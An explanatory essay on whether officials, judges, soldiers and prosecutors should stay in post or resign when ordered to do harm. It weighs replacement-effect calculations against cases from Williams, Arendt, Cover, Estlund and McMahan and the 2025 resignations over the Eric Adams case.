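Suppose an official in a housing ministry has to evict families from land the government wants. She finds legal reasons to delay some evictions, so she does 70 units of harm a year. A zealot in her post would do 100, and an ordinary civil servant would do 75. If C is 20 and a zealot is certain to replace her, she should stay, because R − A is 30, which is more than C. But if the chance of a zealot is only 40%, R is (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 75) = 85, so R − A is 15, which is less than C, and she should leave.

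The time it takes to replace her also matters. If the ministry needs three months to fill the post, and nobody does the work in the meantime, her successor will do only about 64 units of harm in the first year, less than she would do if she stayed.

Officials can't all be right that their replacements would be worse. If two colleagues are each other's likely successors, at most one of them can be right.

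### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams used a case of this kind against utilitarianism. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife having to work is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the research will continue without George, and that the job will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue it with more zeal.

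By the replacement calculation, George should take the job. If his rival's work would do 12 units of harm and his own would do 8, taking the job prevents 4 units of harm and also supports his family. Williams doubted that this was the right answer.

His first complaint was that consequentialism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea he called negative responsibility. It means George has to answer for his rival's zeal as if it were his own. The second complaint was about integrity. George has built his life partly around his opposition to chemical warfare, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to set that aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation. Doing so would make him merely a channel between their projects and the best outcome.

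A consequentialist can reply that George's misery counts too. If working on poison gas would make him wretched enough, C exceeds 4 and he should turn the job down. Williams anticipated this reply and argued that if taking the job is right, a good utilitarian should regard George's distress as a kind of squeamishness, and that it seems odd to let squeamishness decide the matter. But George's distress would hurt him and his family just as much if it rested on a mistake, so it still counts. A nurse likewise takes a patient's terror of needles into account even if the needle is harmless.

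But counting George's distress doesn't really meet the objection. He refuses because he thinks making chemical weapons is wrong, not to avoid feeling bad.

A bolder reply is to accept that George should take the job. The people the gas would kill have commitments too, and they might reasonably ask why George's matter more than their lives. This reply becomes more convincing as the stakes rise. If George could secretly prevent the laboratory from perfecting a weapon that would kill a million people, few would admire him for turning down the job.

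George's information about his rival comes from a man who is recruiting for the laboratory. The rival may have another offer, or the laboratory might leave the post empty for a year. If several chemists refuse, the laboratory may have to pay more or hire someone less able. These details can change the consequentialist's answer, but Williams would object to deciding the question this way even if George knew everything about the other candidates. He and the consequentialist disagree about whether a person may sometimes refuse to do something that would make the world better.

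### Forgetting that it is an evil

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Germany in 1933, heard the replacement argument from people who had stayed in their posts under Hitler. In a 1964 essay, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she answered that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thought totalitarian governments used the argument deliberately, getting officials to accept small evils so that they would get used to larger ones.

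Arendt held that obedience in politics amounts to support. She thought the Nazi regime would have collapsed if enough Germans had stayed at home. That may be true, but one official who stays at home can't make the others do the same.

In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2021) tests her warning against the lives of two lawyers who served in the Third Reich. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped Jews of citizenship, and fought to narrow the definition of who counted as a Jew. He later claimed to have talked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, into sparing 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation to the death camps. Helmuth James von Moltke, a committed opponent of the Nazis, worked for military intelligence, where he pressed the army to obey international law, once arguing against twenty-five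 others.

Luban thinks Lösener probably saved more people than Moltke did, but he doubts that Lösener's calculation was as favorable as it looked. Lösener counted people on race registries, and the status he won for them did not guarantee their safety. Himmler may have had his own reasons for sparing the 20,000. Lösener assumed that a party zealot would replace him, but his superior, who partly sympathized with him, might have chosen someone else. He also held the post for ten years and wrote mainly about the battles he won. In the formula's terms, he probably overestimated R and left out much of A.

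Still, Luban concludes that Arendt's advice to go home is too simple. Neither man's judgment collapsed, and both did good that they could not have done after resigning. Luban thinks officials can be right to stay if they keep resisting, rather than just planning to resist one day, and have some room to maneuver, which usually requires allies.

The examples of two remarkable men show that officials who stay in their posts can soften policy, but not that they often do. Thousands of others stayed with the same intention and softened nothing, and no one has written their biographies.

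Gradual compliance is one reason to expect many such failures. Suppose an official would resign at once if her minister asked her to do 50 units of harm. Instead he asks for 5, then 10, then 15, and so on. If she compares each order only with the one before, she never sees an increase of more than 5, and by the twelfth order she is doing 60. Her colleagues make it easier for her to comply, because each of them sees the others working normally and concludes that nothing terrible can be happening.

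James Thomson, who left the U.S. government over the Vietnam War, described a related mistake he called the "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet about one decision to keep their influence over the next. If an official's influence could prevent 40 units of harm, but there is only a 10% chance that she will ever use it, its expected value is 4 units.

Self-interest also biases people toward staying. The housing official who leaves gives up her salary, and perhaps her pension, so she has a motive to believe that a zealot would replace her. Raising the chance of a zealot from 40% to 100% was enough to reverse the answer, and if she stays, nobody will find out who would have replaced her. She could ask a friend who gains nothing either way to estimate R. She could also write down, before she starts, which order would make her quit. Some people have the opposite bias and resign mainly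 to feel clean, leaving the families on the land to deal with the replacement.

### The judges and the fugitive slaves

Before the Civil War, some judges in the northern United States thought slavery was wrong but applied the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped from it. The legal scholar Robert Cover wrote about these judges in *Justice Accused* (1975). As Levinson and Graber explain in *Justice Accused at 45*, Cover called their problem a "moral-formal dilemma", a conflict between what they believed was just and what they believed the law required.

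Cover thought a judge who considered a fugitive slave law mistaken could apply it, openly rule against it, resign, or cheat by pretending that the law favored the fugitive. Suppose the judge expects to hear ten cases, and an honest reading of the law would free one person in ten because the slaveholder's proof is bad.

| What the judge does | People freed, out of ten | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
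| Applies the law | 1 | His reputation makes the law look more respectable |
| Rules openly against it | 1.9 | He frees the first person, a higher court reverses him, and another judge hears the other nine cases. The ruling gets publicity |
| Resigns | 1, if his successor applies the law too | He can campaign against slavery, but has no more cases |
| Cheats | 3, if nobody notices | Exposure could cost him his post and make lawyers doubt his other rulings |

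If a judge would rule exactly as his successor would, applying the law and resigning free the same number of people, so the prospect of being replaced doesn't justify staying. He needs another reason, such as a fear that a proslavery judge would accept even bad proof.

Cheating comes out best in the table, but its advantage depends on secrecy. If the judge falsely claims to find defects in three cases out of ten and loses his post after five, the expected number freed falls from 3 to 2, which is hardly better than defying the law openly once.

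*Are Judges Bound to Enforce Unjust Laws?* describes a dispute in the 1840s between two abolitionists over what antislavery judges should do. Wendell Phillips thought they should resign, while Lysander Spooner wanted them to stay and give just decisions regardless of the law. Spooner's plan would have worked better in a court that no higher court could reverse. In 1854 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was unconstitutional and freed Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor accused of helping a fugitive named Joshua Glover escape. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1859, when Glover had already been living in Canada for years.

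Most of the judges Cover studied applied the law. In 1851 Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, refused to free Thomas Sims, and federal officers sent him back to slavery in Georgia. Cover found that such judges tended to exaggerate what was at stake in keeping to the law, describe their work as more mechanical than it was, and assign responsibility to others. These habits made the results easier to live with. Some reviewers suspect that the judges were less opposed to slavery than Cover thought, and so felt less conflict over their rulings.

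Judges who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act had one serious argument from outcomes, which was that defying it might break up the Union and start a war. The war came anyway, but a judge in 1851 could not have known that it would. He could have asked, though, how much a single ruling against the Act in Boston would add to the risk.

A reviewer in VQR, an American magazine, argued that when a statute is clear, the legislature deserves the blame, and that judges flatter themselves when they take on society's guilt. This may be fair to the judges, but blaming the legislature instead would not have changed the outcome for Sims, who would still have been in Georgia.

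### Unlawful orders and unwise ones

The Fugitive Slave Acts were cruel, but the Supreme Court upheld them. Other orders are illegal, which changes what an official can expect from refusing. The U.S. military code punishes soldiers who disobey lawful orders. Estlund (2007), in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, notes that soldiers are supposed to presume an order is lawful, but that obeying an illegal order can be illegal too. Lieutenant William Calley claimed he had orders to kill the villagers of My Lai, in Vietnam, but a military appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973 because any person of ordinary sense would have known such an order was unlawful.

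Suppose an accountant's manager gives her a lawful but unwise order to use a clumsy payroll system. Refusing would disrupt the plans of everyone who expects to be paid on Friday, and she can comply while arguing for a better system. If he instead told her to hide a loss from the auditors, nobody would be entitled to rely on her committing fraud, and her refusal would not weaken any rule worth keeping. Her likely replacement would also risk prison and might refuse too, which weakens the argument that she should obey because someone else will do it anyway.

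An order's illegality is therefore a good reason to expect a better outcome from refusing, but not a guarantee of one. Estlund imagines an army that owes its prisoners three meals a day but orders its soldiers to serve two, to save food. He thinks the order is unjust but close enough to justice that soldiers might have to obey it after objecting. A consequentialist would consider how hungry the prisoners are and whether refusing would get them a third meal.

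### Soldiers in an unjust war

Estlund mainly asks whether soldiers should obey ordinary orders to fight in an unjust war. He starts with a jailer. A court has sentenced a man to twenty years for embezzling $1,000, and the jailer can see that anything over five years is indefensible. He could let the man slip away after five. Estlund thinks the jailer should hold him for all twenty, provided that the trial was fair and honest, because the court has already considered what justice requires and the jailer would be substituting his private verdict for the public one.

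Estlund extends this reasoning to an executioner and then to soldiers. If a political system makes a serious public effort to go to war only when war is just, its soldiers should fight even when it makes an honest mistake. The duty lapses outside what he calls the range of error, when the government's case for war is not even close to reasonable or when it is lying. Hitler's soldiers can't use this defense, because nobody in Germany was trying to ensure that the war was just. On Estlund's view, a soldier in 2003 who had good reason to think Iraq was no threat would still have had to fight if the American political system met his standard and the government's contrary belief was not too unreasonable.

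Even resignation is a problem for this view, though it seems a decent compromise because the prisoner stays in jail and the jailer takes no part in keeping him there. If one jailer may resign on the spot, so may the next, and eventually nobody is left to guard the prisoner. Estlund therefore allows resignation with due notice but leaves little room for resigning just to avoid one order.

Jeff McMahan's *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006) rejects the inference from a jailer's duty to obey to a soldier's. McMahan agrees that a jailer shouldn't free a prisoner he believes to be innocent, but doubts that an executioner may kill such a prisoner if he could help him escape. He also argues that courts deserve deference because they presume innocence and follow an impartial procedure that is more reliable than any one person's judgment. No similar procedure governs the decision to go to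 war. In the United States, a president needs authorization from Congress, which is often easy to get when the president's party controls both houses.

McMahan adds that the people who suffer from a mistaken war are usually foreigners. A citizen whom a court wrongly convicts has at least benefited from living under that court. The people of an invaded country got no benefit from the invader's army, so it is unfair to make them suffer to keep that army obedient.

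Neither philosopher adds up outcomes. For a consequentialist, much depends on how allowing soldiers to refuse affects an army. Suppose that letting soldiers judge for themselves stops one of a country's unjust wars but creates a 10% chance of losing a just one. If stopping the unjust war prevents 100 units of harm and losing the just one causes 300, the expected gain is 100 − 30 = 70. If the just war is against an invader who would enslave the country, losing it might cause 1,500 units of harm, and the policy would have an expected loss of 150 − 100 = 50.

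McMahan thinks this danger is small. After groups of Israeli soldiers refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982 and in the occupied territories twenty years later, he saw no sign that Israel was less able to defend itself. *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War* (McMahan 2011) concedes that dictatorships punish refusal savagely, so a norm of refusing could put democracies at a disadvantage. But people whose homes are under attack seldom need persuading to fight, and he doubts that anyone can name many just defensive wars that were lost because soldiers mistakenly thought it wrong to fight. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, as he partly admits, because most soldiers in the past believed they did no wrong by fighting in any war. In *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers* (2013), he argues that armies should let soldiers opt out of particular wars for reasons of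 conscience.

Venezia and Sánchez Brígido object in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) that Estlund doesn't adequately distinguish the seriously wrong orders that bind soldiers from those that don't. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund defends obedience under stricter conditions than before. The government must have done all that anyone could expect to avoid an unjust war and weighed any significant evidence the soldier has. Few governments meet these conditions, and Estlund had already written that declarations of war have often lacked the authority to bind soldiers. He and McMahan may therefore disagree about fewer actual wars than their theories suggest.

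One soldier's refusal seldom stops a war, since the army will send someone else. But it can matter a great deal to prisoners if his replacement is more willing to shoot them than he is, or less willing.

### The prosecutors and the mayor

In February 2025 Emil Bove, then acting US deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. *Three more prosecutors resign in aftermath of dismissal of case* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that the order was based on the help Adams could give with President Trump's immigration agenda, rather than on the merits of the case.

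Before resigning on February 13, Danielle Sassoon, the acting U.S. attorney in Manhattan, wrote to the attorney general that she could not make Bove's arguments in good faith, and asked for a meeting. Her letter is now in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). Bove replied that nobody upholds the Constitution by disobeying direct orders that carry out an elected president's policy, as Axios reported in *Trump's DOJ is at war with its own prosecutors* (2025). He had a point about prosecutors who block policies they merely dislike. But Sassoon thought the law did not support dismissal, and her resignation left Bove free to find somebody else.

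Bove turned to the department's public integrity section, which prosecutes corrupt officials. Its acting chief resigned too. On February 14 he met the remaining lawyers. The Independent, citing Reuters, reported that they had an hour to choose someone to sign the motion, or he would fire them, but a CNN report carried by KION described no explicit threat, although the resignations had made the stakes clear. The lawyers considered resigning together, but Ed Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, eventually signed, reportedly to take the pressure off his colleagues. The article *It Was Never Going to Be Me* adds that he allegedly also wanted to protect the section's other cases.

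The difference between the two reports can change whether signing was the better choice. Suppose Sullivan's signature did 20 units of harm by making the motion look more respectable, and losing the whole section would have done 50. If there was a 70% chance that Bove would fire everyone, signing prevented 35 units of expected harm and was the better choice. If the chance was 20%, signing prevented only 10 and was the worse choice. Signing also did less good if the department was likely to break up the section later anyway.

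Refusal would probably not have stopped the motion. Bove put his own name on it, along with Sullivan and a supervisor, Antoinette Bacon, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The department had asked for a dismissal that would let it bring the charges back later (*United States of America v. Eric Adams*, Ho, 2025). On April 2, Judge Dale Ho instead dismissed them permanently, so that the government could not use them as leverage over the mayor. He wrote that courts can't force prosecutors to proceed, but that everything about the request "smacks of a bargain" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The resignations didn't save the prosecution. They may have helped to deny the government that leverage by drawing attention to the alleged bargain, although Ho could have seen much of it in the motion, which mentioned immigration policy.

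Later that month, three more of the Manhattan prosecutors resigned. They said the department would take them back only if they expressed regret and admitted wrongdoing. By then, at least eleven prosecutors had left over the case, according to the ABA Journal article *3 Eric Adams prosecutors won't confess 'wrongdoing when there was none'*. They would not be there to prosecute future corruption cases. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, denied that dropping the case was illegal or unethical.

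Sassoon, who refused to file the motion, and Sullivan, who agreed to, could both have chosen well because they chose at different times, even though one of the prosecutors who resigned wrote that only a "fool" or a "coward" would file it. The order was already public when Sassoon refused, but hers was the first refusal, and her letter gave an insider's case against the order. By the time Sullivan had to decide, the refusals were national news, so another would have added less, and his colleagues' jobs may have depended on his answer.
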